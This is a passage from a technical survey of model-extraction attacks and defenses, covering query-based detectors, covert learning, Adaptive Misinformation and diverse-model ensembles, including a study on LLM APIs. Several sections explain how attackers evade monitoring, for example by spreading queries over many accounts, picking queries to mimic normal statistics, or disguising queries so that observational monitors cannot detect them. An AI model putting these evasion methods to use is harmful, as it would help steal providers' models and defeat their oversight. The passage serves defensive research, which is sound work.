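A tighter threshold would avoid flagging the car but miss more attackers. Hooda and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study this trade-off for detectors that compare queries to catch attackers searching for adversarial examples. They derive upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of encoders and relate them to the false positive rate. SEAT targets a different attack, but it also compares queries and needs a threshold. Against adaptive attackers, Zhang and colleagues claim only that SEAT makes extraction more expensive.

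### How hard the queries are to classify

HODA ("Hardness-Oriented Detection of Model Extraction Attacks") uses a record of how the victim learned. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues (2021) save copies of the victim at different stages of its training and run each query through all of them. If ŷ_e(x) is the label that the copy from stage e gives to input x, and E is the final stage, the hardness of x is the earliest stage after which the label no longer changes:

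h(x) = min { e : ŷ_e(x) = ŷ_{e+1}(x) = … = ŷ_E(x) }

For example, if five successive copies label a picture "dog, cat, cat, cat, cat", its hardness is 2. A picture labelled "cat, dog, frog, cat, frog" has hardness 5. Labels for clear examples of a class tend to settle early. Labels for pictures that fit none of the classes often keep changing, because small changes in the network are enough to move these pictures across a boundary.

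HODA collects the hardness values of a client's queries in a histogram and compares it with the histogram for normal inputs. The provider needs only the saved copies and the inputs, so HODA works the same way when the API returns only labels. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report high detection rates, but they claim this only for attackers with little or no data from the victim's task.

An attacker without task data might still imitate the normal histogram. The attacker already trains a surrogate, so they could save copies of it at each stage of training, use them to estimate the hardness of every available photograph, and send a selection with a normal mix of hardness. This would work better the more closely hardness in the surrogate matches hardness in the victim. Selecting photographs this way would also perhaps exclude many that would improve the surrogate.

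### Classifying each query on its own

To detect Knockoff Nets attacks, Atli and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, trained a second model to separate images that belong to the victim's task from images that don't. It classifies each query individually, so it needs no client history.

How well this can work depends on the task. Photographs of the retina look nothing like ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the two are easy to separate. Separating queries is harder for the victim model that recognises 256 kinds of object, because many of its classes also appear in ImageNet, and an attacker's picture of a dog may be one that an honest customer would also send.

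The approach fails when the attacker has images close to the victim's task. Atli and colleagues argue that the attacker in the original Knockoff Nets experiments is weaker than a realistic one, who may have such images. They found that this stronger attacker can steal complex models effectively and evade the known defenses. The second classifier lets the queries through because they are the kind of image it was trained to accept. Making it stricter would also reject honest customers, because their queries no longer differ in content from the attacker's.

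This attacker also gets past VarDetect and HODA if the data are close enough, and past SEAT if the images are all different. The natural images that help an attacker avoid detection can also produce a better surrogate.

### Attacks spread over many accounts

Most of these detectors analyze one account at a time, so an attacker can evade them by splitting queries across several accounts. The best way to split the queries depends on the detector.

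An attacker can evade a detector that looks for similar pairs by sending related queries from different accounts. In the MetaMind attack, Papernot and colleagues turned 100 handwritten digits into 6,400 queries, or 64 versions of each digit. Someone with 64 accounts could send one version of every digit from each account. Each account's 100 queries would then come from 100 different originals, so SEAT would have no altered copies to match, and PRADA would have too few distances to run its normality test.

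Splitting queries across accounts works less well against detectors that compare distributions, because each account's queries still differ from honest ones. Splitting mainly makes the evidence from each account noisier. As a hypothetical example, suppose attack queries score an average of 0.3 standard deviations higher than honest ones on some measure, such as hardness. The provider flags an account when its average score is more than two standard errors above the honest average, a rule that also flags about 2% of honest accounts.

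| Queries per account | Attack accounts flagged |
|---|---|
| 100 | 84% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 4 | 8% |

With four queries per account, the attacker is only slightly more likely to be detected than an honest client. But if the provider can link 25 of these accounts, it has 100 queries to test and the detection rate returns to 84%. A classifier that evaluates each query separately, like that of Atli and colleagues, isn't affected by splitting queries across accounts.

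Detection therefore depends on linking accounts. Extraction Warning measures what a group of colluding clients could learn from their combined queries, but the provider must first know which clients to combine. A service with 1,000 clients has 499,500 possible pairs, about 166 million possible groups of three and more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible groups of 64. The provider has to narrow the search using evidence from outside the queries, such as payment cards, network addresses and sign-up times. An attacker can vary all of these at some expense, and honest users at the same university may share a network address.

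Alternatively, the provider can pool all its clients' traffic and test it together. This removes the need to link accounts, but honest traffic dilutes the attack, as it did in Schwarzer and colleagues' tests. Even when a pooled test raises an alarm, the provider still has to work out which accounts to block.

Limits on accounts may be more useful for raising the attacker's costs. If the provider allows 100 queries per account and each new account costs the attacker $2, 60,000 queries require 600 accounts, which cost $1,200, compared with $60 to $120 for the queries themselves. The $2 is invented, and the real cost depends on how strictly the provider checks identities. Stricter checks also burden every honest customer who signs up.

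### Text-only APIs

With language models too, query detectors seem able to recognise an unusual way of asking questions but have difficulty with natural queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted three detectors to text by turning each query into a vector and testing batches of 50. One attack, SeqKD, draws its queries from a fixed pool, 80% of which consists of real requests from chatbot users. PRADA and SEAT each flagged 5% of its batches, and a detector based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions, flagged none. Another attack, QEDKS, expanded three seed questions into 997 templated and follow-up questions. SEAT and the MMD detector flagged every batch, but PRADA flagged none. The MMD detector's result on SeqKD is especially credible because two of the benchmark's researchers,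 Liu and Dong, had helped design that detector. The false positive rates are much less certain because they were measured on only four honest batches. PRADA's rate of 25% means one false alarm, and even a detector that raised none could have a true rate of up to about 50%. Batches of 50 are also small, and larger ones might reveal more.

### Covert learning

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that a better detector could solve these problems. They asked whether a client can learn a function by querying it while an observer who sees every query and answer learns almost nothing. One of their motivating examples is a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test compounds but doesn't want the laboratory to discover what the company has learned. The same question applies to an attacker and a provider who monitors queries.

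Their definition has two requirements. First, with probability at least 1 − δ, the client must end up with a model whose error is at most ε above that of the best model in some chosen class. Second, an efficient simulator with access only to random examples from the function must be able to produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one. The observer can therefore learn only what random examples would reveal. This is only worth achieving for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn when the client can choose the queries.

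The method relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). A parity function picks out some of the bits in its input and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Anyone with enough correct examples can work out which bits it uses by solving linear equations. But if some of the answers are randomly wrong, cryptographers know of no efficient method, and the LPN assumption is that none exists.

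In a simplified example, the victim model returns the parity of the first and third of its four input bits. A client could discover which bits matter by querying 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, but a monitor would easily detect the pattern. A covert client that wants the answer for 1000 therefore disguises that query, and does the same for the others.

1. The client sends random inputs and receives their labels. Two of them are 0110, with label 1, and 1011, with label 0.
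2. The client secretly chooses these two and adds them bit by bit, so that two 1s make 0. The result is 1101. The client then flips a random bit, here the last one, to get the mask 1100.
3. Adding the mask to 1000 gives 0100, which the client sends. The victim returns 0.
4. The client adds the labels of the two secret inputs to this answer: 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. This is the correct label for 1000.

The last step works because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities. The flipped bit didn't affect the answer because the function ignores the fourth bit. If the client had flipped the first or third bit, the decoded answer would have been wrong, so the noise must be low enough for the client to recover the function despite some errors. The noise also protects the client, because without it the observer could solve linear equations to find the mask. Under the LPN assumption, the noise makes the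 disguised queries look like random bits.

Canetti and Karchmer extend the technique to decision trees of polynomial size, whose number of nodes grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits. Any function on bits can be written as a weighted sum of parity functions, and parities that each use only a few bits are enough to approximate a small decision tree. The client sends disguised queries and combines many of the answers to find the parities with large weights, since each answer is too noisy to decode individually. The surrogate then predicts the sign of the weighted sum of these parities.

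### The limit on monitoring

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, applied this to model stealing. He considers "observational" defenses, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from copying the model. He shows that if a strong version of the LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defense can meet a basic form of completeness and also be sound for victim models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. The strong version says that LPN remains hard even for algorithms with almost exponential running time.

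Suppose honest clients send random inputs, and a monitor flags 1% of these clients. If it flagged covert clients much more often, it could efficiently distinguish disguised queries from random ones, which the LPN assumption rules out. So it must flag about 1% of covert clients too, and the rest finish with a working surrogate. The attacker doesn't need to know which monitor the provider uses or adapt any queries to it.

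The theorem also rules out one possible defense. Karchmer shows that monitoring could provably protect a model that is hard to learn from random examples, if the monitor allowed only clients who learn no more than they would from random examples. A covert client's queries look random to the monitor, but the client knows the secret masks and can use them to learn much more from the answers.

The result is too narrow to rule out monitoring in general. It assumes that LPN is hard, which is unproven, although cryptographers have studied the problem for a long time. It also concerns decision trees, and the original attack assumes that normal inputs are uniformly random bits. Random bits sent to an image classifier would look like television static, which a monitor could easily spot. Karchmer extends the attack to some distributions in which features are independent but not uniform, though only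 for functions that depend on a few features. This still doesn't cover image classifiers, because pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

The theorem also guarantees only that the number of queries is polynomial, which could be far more than an attacker can make. *Locally Covert Learning*, by Holmgren and Jawale (2023), studies a related setting in which the client divides its queries among k servers. Any k − 1 of them working together learn no more than random examples would reveal, but the number of queries grows exponentially with k.

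Attackers hardly need covert learning to steal image classifiers, though, because querying with ordinary photographs is often enough. The theorem matters more for models that can't be learned from ordinary inputs, where a provider might otherwise expect monitoring to work.

The theorem doesn't cover a provider who also verifies identities, charges for queries or returns some wrong labels. Canetti and Karchmer do give a version of covert learning that handles an observer who changes the answers, for clients who already have some correctly labelled examples. The client randomly alternates between learning and sending test queries whose answers it can check. Since the two kinds of query look alike, the observer can't falsify only the answers used for learning. But this protects the client only from accepting a bad model. If the client detects false answers, it may have to stop without a surrogate,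 in which case the provider has still prevented the theft.

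## Do wrong labels for out-of-distribution inputs ruin the surrogate?

When a detector raises an alarm, the attacker keeps every label already collected. A provider can instead check each query as it arrives and return a wrong label whenever the input looks unlike the victim's training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed such a defense in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, and later work on both attacks and defenses uses it as a test case.

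Kariyappa and Qureshi claim that all existing attacks produce out-of-distribution inputs because attackers are short of data. Someone who wants to copy a flower classifier but has few flower photographs must either alter those few or send pictures of other things. If they are right, the provider can label flowers correctly and everything else wrongly, and the attacker ends up training on a mostly mislabelled dataset. The defense judges each input on its own, so using many accounts doesn't help the attacker.

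### How the defense chooses a label

Even when the API hides the scores, the provider can look at the victim's highest one, called the maximum softmax probability. (Softmax is the network's last step, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.) If y_max is this value and τ is a threshold, then

x is in-distribution if y_max > τ, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

Kariyappa and Qureshi found that a CIFAR-10 classifier's maximum probability was high for most test images, which represented honest users' queries. It was lower for inputs from Jacobian-based augmentation and for photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other categories.

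Networks sometimes give high scores to unfamiliar inputs too, so the provider trains the victim with a technique called outlier exposure. This adds a set of unrelated pictures to the training data and penalises the network unless it gives all classes equal probability on them. The training loss becomes

E[L(f(x), y)] + w · E[L(f(x′), U)]

Here f is the victim model, x is an ordinary training image with label y, x′ is an outlier, and U is the uniform distribution over the classes. L is the cross-entropy, which grows as the prediction moves away from the target, and w is the weight given to the outliers. After this training, a ten-class victim should assign each class a probability of about 10% on an unfamiliar image.

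The wrong labels come from a second network, the misinformation model f̂. The provider trains it on the victim's own training data with a reverse cross-entropy loss:

−log(1 − f̂(x)_y)

The term f̂(x)_y is the probability that the misinformation model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 2.30 when this probability is 0.9 and 0.01 when it is 0.01. The model learns to avoid the correct class, but the loss doesn't specify which wrong class to choose.

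Finally, the provider blends the two outputs:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the blend almost a switch. α drops from over 0.99 to under 0.01 as y_max rises from 0.005 below τ to 0.005 above it.

An API that returns only labels sends the top class of y′. Outside that narrow band, this is the victim's top class when y_max is above τ and the misinformation model's top class when y_max is below τ. Suppose τ is 0.7 and a client sends a photograph of a lion to a classifier that has no lion class. If the victim's highest score is 0.55, for "cat", then α is practically 1 and the client might receive "horse". A clear photograph of a cat with a score of 0.96 still gets "cat". But an honest customer's blurred photograph of a cat, with a score of 0.64, also falls below the threshold and gets a wrong label.

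A higher τ therefore flags more inputs from both attackers and honest customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi write at one point that lowering τ catches more out-of-distribution inputs, but by their equation it catches fewer.

They also describe the wrong predictions as uncorrelated with the victim's, and therefore uninformative. This is slightly too strong, because a network can avoid the correct class only if it has learned to recognise it. Among ten equally likely classes, a correct label carries log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits of information, while a label known to be wrong carries log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits. With only two classes, a label known to be wrong identifies the right one, so the defense depends entirely on the attacker not knowing which labels are wrong. The misinformation model may also agree with the victim about the lion, because its training covers only in-distribution images.

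### The original experiments

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defense on four image classifiers. In the Knockoff Nets attack, the attacker sent 50,000 images from a different dataset.

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy without the defense | Outliers in the victim's training | Attacker's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.4% | Japanese characters | Handwritten letters |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 91.5% | Japanese characters | Handwritten letters and digits |
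| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| 17 kinds of flower (Flowers-17) | 98.2% | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |

The second attack used Jacobian-based augmentation, with 150 seed images and six rounds. In both attacks, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, which favours the attacker.

Their main comparison is with Prediction Poisoning, a defense that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2019. During training, a surrogate changes its parameters in a direction calculated from the victim's scores. Prediction Poisoning alters the scores so that this direction is as far as possible from the right one. It does this for every query, so honest customers also get wrong answers if the alteration is large enough to change the top class.

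On Flowers-17, with both defenses adjusted so that the victim's accuracy was about 91%, the Knockoff Nets surrogate reached 63.6% accuracy under Prediction Poisoning and only 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. Random guessing would give about 6%. Honest users lost about seven points of accuracy at this setting, so the abstract's claim that Adaptive Misinformation lowers surrogate accuracy by up to 40% while reducing honest users' accuracy by less than 0.5% must refer to a milder one.

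The comparison also depends on the API returning scores. When Prediction Poisoning altered the scores so much that the victim's accuracy fell to 0%, surrogates for MNIST and Flowers-17 still reached close to 50%. Kariyappa and Qureshi explain that the altered scores remain correlated with the originals, so a surrogate can learn from them even when the top class is wrong. An API that returns only labels hides most of this correlation, so Prediction Poisoning should do better in the comparison there.

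Kariyappa and Qureshi also tried an attacker who ignored the scores and trained only on top labels, the same information a hard-label API returns. For Knockoff Nets, the surrogates were less accurate than those trained on scores. For the Jacobian attack, labels sometimes gave better surrogates than scores, depending on how strictly the provider set the defense. With labels only, Adaptive Misinformation's trade-off between victim and surrogate accuracy was "comparable or slightly better" than that of Prediction Poisoning, a much smaller lead than on Flowers-17.

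### An independent test with labels only

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Adaptive Misinformation in *ModelGuard*, which proposes a competing defense that perturbs scores. They trained every victim with outlier exposure and chose thresholds between 0.25 and 0.7 that had little effect on honest users. In the runs below, the attacker trained only on top labels. The Knockoff Nets attacker sent 50,000 photographs, from ImageNet for the first two tasks and from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version with 200 categories, for the others. The T-RND attacker started from 1,000 natural images. Each cell gives accuracy without the defense, then with it.

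| Victim's task | Victim | Knockoff Nets surrogate | T-RND surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 85.7% → 84.2% | 72.5% → 67.2% | 29.9% → 22.0% |
| 200 bird species | 82.2% → 81.2% | 49.1% → 27.3% | 11.5% → 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% → 74.3% | 55.5% → 52.8% | 22.6% → 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% → 92.4% | 83.5% → 80.3% | 62.6% → 53.7% |

The defense worked well on the bird task, where the Knockoff Nets surrogate lost 22 points and honest users lost one. On the other three tasks, that surrogate lost only 3 to 5 points and remained usable.

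The likely reason is that the attacker's photographs match some tasks more closely than others. Many of the 256 object classes also appear in ImageNet, but almost none of the bird species do. The CIFAR classes are everyday things, such as cats and lorries, that are also common in Tiny ImageNet. The victim can label many of the matching photographs with high confidence, so they pass the threshold and the attacker receives correct labels.

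The outliers used in training may matter too. For the CIFAR victims, Tang and colleagues used photographs of house numbers. A network trained to give flat scores to house numbers may not do the same for photographs of furniture or food. For their CIFAR-10 victim, Kariyappa and Qureshi used ImageNet, which covers far more of what an attacker might send. But a provider can't know which pictures an attacker will choose.

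### When the attacker's images resemble the task

Like the detectors, this defense is weak against an attacker whose unlabelled images come from the same source as honest customers' images. If τ flags 3% of honest queries, it also flags about 3% of the attacker's, so about 97% of the attacker's labels still come from the victim. The few wrong labels do little harm to the surrogate. To give this attacker wrong labels half the time, the provider would have to give them to honest customers just as often.

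Even unrelated photographs can be difficult to recognise as out-of-distribution. According to *HODA*, Atli and colleagues found that two standard detection methods, Baseline and ODIN, performed poorly on Knockoff Nets queries. Baseline thresholds the highest score, as Adaptive Misinformation does, but without outlier exposure. *MISLEADER* (2025) criticises defenses for assuming that attackers send out-of-distribution inputs, and proposes an ensemble defense that does not assume this.

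An attacker can also seek out suitable images. A real API's documentation would normally name the classes, so someone who knows that the victim classifies birds can download bird photographs. Many will show species outside the victim's 200, but they are closer to its training data than pictures of lorries, so more of them should pass the threshold.

### Attackers who know about the defense

Kariyappa and Qureshi consider two ways an attacker might adapt, one of which is to copy the victim and the defense as a single system. They argue that the victim itself answers only a small fraction of the attacker's queries, so a good copy would need many more queries unless the attacker can reliably produce in-distribution inputs. They add that the provider can notice and blacklist a client who sends many out-of-distribution inputs.

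The extra queries need not be expensive. If the defense flags 80% of queries, 250,000 queries yield 50,000 correct labels and cost $250 to $500 at the prices Orekondy and colleagues cite. The greater difficulty is that the correct labels are mixed with up to 200,000 wrong ones. Blacklisting also restores the attacker's reason to use several accounts.

The other adaptation is to work out which answers came from the victim and train only on those. When an API returns scores, a high top score suggests that the victim answered. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that filtering this way still leaves few usable answers, and that the provider can smooth the victim's scores or sharpen the misinformation model's until the two look alike. An API that returns only labels doesn't give the attacker this clue. The published version of Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020) also concedes that customers who rely on confidence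 scores can't use the defense, but a label-only API has no such customers.

A hard-label attacker would have to look for the wrong labels in some other way. The attacker could, for example, train a first surrogate on all the answers, discard the labels that differ from its confident predictions, and train again. The surrogate could also help choose later queries that the victim is likely to treat as in-distribution. Kariyappa and Qureshi test neither method, and they respond to adaptive attacks with arguments but no experiments.

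*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) is more pessimistic. It cites earlier work to argue that attackers can make Adaptive Misinformation ineffective by adapting how they construct queries. It also cites a theoretical result that extraction is inevitable even with hard labels and randomised defenses, because any reasonably accurate model leaks information. The argument clearly applies here in one respect, since the defense must correctly label the inputs it accepts to serve honest customers, and an attacker who finds enough of those inputs can learn from them. Whether the attack is practical depends on how many queries that takes.

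### Learning to undo the defense

*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more general way around defenses that alter a victim's outputs. The attacker first detects which defense is in place, then trains a network, called a restorer, to recover the original outputs. Tang and colleagues implemented a version in which the attacker already knows the defense. In this version, the attacker trains 20 small models on public data, applies the defense to their predictions, and trains the restorer on a million pairs of altered and original scores. The attacker then runs the API's answers through the restorer and trains a surrogate on the results.

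Tang and colleagues tested this attack on an API that returned only correct top labels. Compared with training directly on the labels, the restorer changed the accuracy of Knockoff Nets surrogates very little:

- 72.5% to 73.2% on the 256 kinds of object
- 49.1% to 48.9% on birds
- 55.5% to 57.1% on CIFAR-100
- 83.5% to 84.8% on CIFAR-10

This is expected, because all score vectors with the same top class produce the same label. A restorer that receives "cat" can't distinguish an original probability of 0.95 from one of 0.40, so at best it can return an average set of scores for "cat".

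Tang and colleagues also built a stronger attack, which looks up all the original scores that could have produced an altered output and averages them. When Adaptive Misinformation returned scores, the attack raised surrogate accuracy on birds from 52.1% to 71.6%, about the same as with no defense. The test favored the attacker, because the researchers filled the lookup table with samples near the victim's true scores, and a real attacker wouldn't have those scores. Against the labels-only API, the attack reached 33.8% on birds, well below the 49.1% from ordinary training.

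D-DAE had limited success against Adaptive Misinformation even when the API returned scores. It raised surrogate accuracy by about one point on the task with 256 kinds of object but lowered it on the other three tasks, including by 13 points on birds. The restorer receives only the output, which for a flagged input comes from a separate network and so may contain little trace of the victim's scores.

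None of these tests combined D-DAE with both wrong labels and a labels-only API. A restorer would have even less information in that setting, because the label "cat" could come from either network. It might still learn that some labels are wrong more often than others, but it couldn't identify which individual labels were wrong. Hard labels therefore seem to protect Adaptive Misinformation from attacks that try to invert it.

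### Training a surrogate that tolerates wrong labels

If the surrogate can learn despite wrong labels, the attacker doesn't have to identify them. The hard-label attack in *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) turned out to handle wrong labels well. It adds two steps to the usual extraction loop, both of which involve covering parts of images.

The erasing step tries to recover some of the information that a hard label leaves out. Wang and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet photograph that a bird classifier scored 0.136 for one species of hummingbird and 0.117 for a yellowthroat. Different parts of the picture supported the two classes, but a hard label reports only the hummingbird. The attacker can get at the other class as follows:

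1. Use the current surrogate to map which parts of the image contribute most to its predicted class.
2. Cover a rectangle around one of these parts with random pixels. Repeat this several times and keep the version for which the surrogate gives the original label the lowest score.
3. From all the covered images, send the victim those for which the surrogate's prediction is most confident, and add the answers to the training set.

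If the victim's label changes when part of the image is covered, the attacker learns about another class in the picture. If the label stays the same, the surrogate was relying on the wrong part of the image, and training on both the original and covered versions helps correct this. The covered images count towards the query budget.

The self-training step needs no queries. The attacker takes unlabelled photographs, covers random rectangles in several copies of each, and averages the surrogate's scores over the copies. The attacker then trains the next surrogate using these averages as labels, alongside the victim's labels.

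Self-training can reduce the damage from wrong labels when they follow no simple pattern, because a network can then fit them only by memorising individual images. If the API labels most photographs of lions "cat" and a few "horse" or "ship", the surrogate can learn "cat" from the majority. Averaging its predictions over covered copies of an image weakens the influence of details it memorised from a single image, and the next surrogate trains on many of these smoother labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. Self-training would help less if the misinformation model labelled nearly all flagged lions "horse", because "horse" would then be the majority label.

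Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 victim that returned only labels, with a budget of 30,000 ImageNet queries. They compared the attack with Knockoff Nets and two versions of ActiveThief, one that picks images to cover the data widely and one that picks the images the surrogate is least certain about. The table shows accuracy for the victim and each surrogate.

| Defense setting | Victim | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief, wide coverage | ActiveThief, uncertain pictures | Black-Box Dissector | Dissector without self-training |
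|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.56% | 74.44% | 74.24% | 74.21% | 80.47% | 79.02% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, τ = 0.5 | 91.23% | 74.13% | 69.14% | 71.61% | 79.95% | 78.66% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, τ = 0.7 | 89.10% | 73.61% | 59.78% | 64.84% | 78.25% | 73.61% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, τ = 0.9 | 85.14% | 54.98% | 50.19% | 51.07% | 74.40% | 61.81% |
| Prediction Poisoning, 0.5 | 91.56% | 71.83% | 73.75% | 72.07% | 80.01% | 78.87% |
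| Prediction Poisoning, 0.8 | 89.45% | 58.01% | 60.89% | 65.83% | 79.23% | 76.49% |

Raising τ lowers the accuracy of both the victim and the surrogates, as the equation predicts. At the strictest setting, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets surrogate by 19.5 points but that of the Black-Box Dissector surrogate by only 6.1. The victim lost 6.4 points, so the defense harmed honest users slightly more than it harmed the second attacker.

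Self-training accounts for most of the resistance. Removing it lowered the attack's accuracy by only 1.5 points without a defense, but by 12.6 points at τ = 0.9. Erasing matters more when there is no defense, where removing it lowered accuracy from 80.47% to 76.12%. Its value under the defense is less clear, because the version without self-training beat Knockoff Nets by about 7 points at τ = 0.9 but tied with it at 73.61% at τ = 0.7. The identical figures may be a coincidence or a copying error. Erasing also works only if the victim returns its own prediction. The hummingbird photograph's highest score was 0.136, which is below every threshold mentioned here, so its label would come from the misinformation model.

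The defense hurt ActiveThief more than Knockoff Nets at τ = 0.5 and 0.7, although all three attacks performed almost equally without it. If the surrogate has low confidence on a picture, the victim probably does too, so ActiveThief may be selecting the inputs that the defense flags. Selecting pictures for wide coverage could have a similar effect by favouring unusual ones. Attackers who expect this defense may therefore do better with random photographs, or with pictures that the surrogate classifies confidently.

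These results also change the comparison with Prediction Poisoning. At settings where the victim's accuracy is similar (τ = 0.7 for Adaptive Misinformation and 0.8 for Prediction Poisoning), Knockoff Nets reached 73.61% under Adaptive Misinformation and 58.01% under Prediction Poisoning. For the other attacks, the two defenses were within about 3 points of each other. With hard labels, Prediction Poisoning also becomes selective in practice, because a limited change to the scores can alter the top class only when the leading scores are close. This would explain why its milder setting lowered Knockoff Nets by 2.6 points without changing the victim's accuracy.

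The test may understate what Adaptive Misinformation can do. Its detector is weaker without outlier exposure, and Wang and colleagues describe ordinary training for their victims and don't mention outlier exposure in the main paper. The test also used CIFAR-10, where Tang and colleagues found that the defense had little effect on Knockoff Nets even with outlier exposure. Black-Box Dissector hasn't been tested against the defense on a task like identifying bird species, where far more of the attacker's labels are probably wrong and self-training would have fewer correct ones to build on. Even without a defense, its best surrogate for birds agreed with the victim on only 48.5% of test images.

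## Can a model be trained so that its labels are hard to learn from?

Adaptive Misinformation adds a filter to an ordinary victim model. In several later defenses, the provider instead trains the victim itself to label task inputs correctly and to give misleading answers on other inputs.

### An ensemble that disagrees on unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, replaced the victim with an Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM). In their experiments, the ensemble had five networks, called members, and only one of them answered each query. They observed that existing attacks rely on the victim's predictions changing smoothly. If similar inputs usually get the same label, a surrogate trained on some inputs can predict the labels of others near them. EDM is meant to remove this regularity for unfamiliar inputs.

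The provider trains the N members together on labelled task images and unlabelled outliers, using the loss

(1/N) Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x), y) + λ · log Σ_{a<b} exp(cos(f_a(x′), f_b(x′)))

The first part is the members' average cross-entropy on a task image x with label y, which trains every member to be accurate on the task. The second part compares the members' class probabilities on an outlier x′, two members at a time, using the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 if two members give identical probabilities and 0 if they put all their probability on different classes. Five members make ten pairs, so the second part (before multiplying by λ) is 3.30 when every cosine is 1 and 2.30 when every cosine is 0.

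A hash function H then selects which member answers (index = 1 + (H(x) mod N)). An ordinary cryptographic hash would change if a single pixel changed, so an attacker could reach every member by making tiny alterations to one image. Kariyappa and colleagues instead use a small network trained on an unrelated secret task. For the CIFAR and flower victims, this task was reading house numbers. The small network outputs a digit even for a photograph of a lorry, and the digit and the network's confidence in it together select a member. The choice usually stays the same if the attacker rotates or brightens the photograph.

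Honest customers should get the same label from any of the five members, because all of them learned the task. EDM's reported loss of accuracy is less than half a percentage point.

### A toy example with three members

Suppose a victim model sorts points on a plane into classes A, B and C. All the task data lie on a horizontal line, with A on the left, B in the middle and C on the right. The attacker has no task data and queries nine points on a second line, some distance above the first.

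An ordinary victim might extend its boundaries straight up, so the nine queries get the labels A, A, A, B, B, B, C, C, C. A surrogate needs only two boundaries to fit these labels. If it extends them straight down, it also classifies the task data correctly.

Now suppose the victim is an ensemble whose three members agree on the lower line but not on the upper one.

| Part of the upper line | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Members that answer | Labels returned |
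|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | B | C | 2, 1, 3 | B, A, C |
| Middle | B | C | A | 3, 2, 1 | A, C, B |
| Right | C | A | B | 1, 3, 2 | C, B, A |

Any surrogate that gives each part of the line a single label matches three of the nine answers, which is no better than guessing. To match all nine, it needs eight boundaries, and an attacker can't use their positions to find the two boundaries on the task data. An attacker who could pick out member 1's answers would recover both, so the defense depends on keeping the hash secret. Real networks also disagree less perfectly than these three.

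### How much EDM harms the surrogate

Kariyappa and colleagues tested EDM against Knockoff Nets and both versions of the Jacobian attack, with a limit of 50,000 queries. The Knockoff Nets attacker sent images from a dataset other than the victim's, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 victim and indoor scenes for the flower victim. Each cell gives the surrogate's accuracy without the defense, then with it.

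| Victim's task | Knockoff Nets, labels only | Knockoff Nets, scores | Jacobian attack, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 61.2% → 41.3% | 90.2% → 51.3% | 81.5% → 72.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 28.6% → 15.6% | 34.8% → 15.3% | 71.0% → 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.6% → 55.0% | 85.4% → 68.5% | 19.0% → 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.5% → 24.7% | 53.0% → 41.2% | 4.2% → 3.8% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 56.3% → 28.7% | 69.9% → 30.2% | 11.8% → 11.0% |

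The abstract's claim that EDM lowers surrogate accuracy by up to 39.7% comes from the flower classifier when its API returned scores. When the API returned only labels, the largest drop was 27.6 points, also on flowers. The defense had less effect with labels than with scores on every task except CIFAR-10, partly because surrogates trained on labels from undefended victims were already less accurate.

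EDM was much less effective against the Jacobian attack. Many of that attack's queries are altered task images, which stay close to inputs on which the ensemble's members agree. The attack failed on the CIFAR and flower victims even without a defense, so those results are weak evidence of how well EDM works. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) groups EDM with Adaptive Misinformation as defenses that rely on an attacker's lack of data. EDM therefore shares Adaptive Misinformation's weakness against an attacker with plenty of task images.

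Kariyappa and colleagues also compared EDM with Adaptive Misinformation at equal benign accuracy, attacking both with Knockoff Nets using scores. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 77.2% accuracy under Adaptive Misinformation and 68.5% under EDM. EDM also did better on three other tasks, by as much as 32 points on digits, while Adaptive Misinformation was slightly ahead on flowers. They don't report this comparison for an API that returns only labels.

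Switching between networks gives little protection unless the provider has trained them to disagree. When the API returned scores, an ensemble trained without the second part of the loss, which makes the networks disagree, left the CIFAR-10 surrogate at 84.3% accuracy, about one percentage point lower than with no defense.

EDM takes five times as much computation to train as a single network, and the provider has to store five networks. Answering a query takes little extra computation because only one member runs. For CIFAR-10, the hash network adds about 2.5%. A large service that already runs several copies of its model could avoid the extra memory by putting a different member on each machine.

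### An attacker who averages the ensemble's answers

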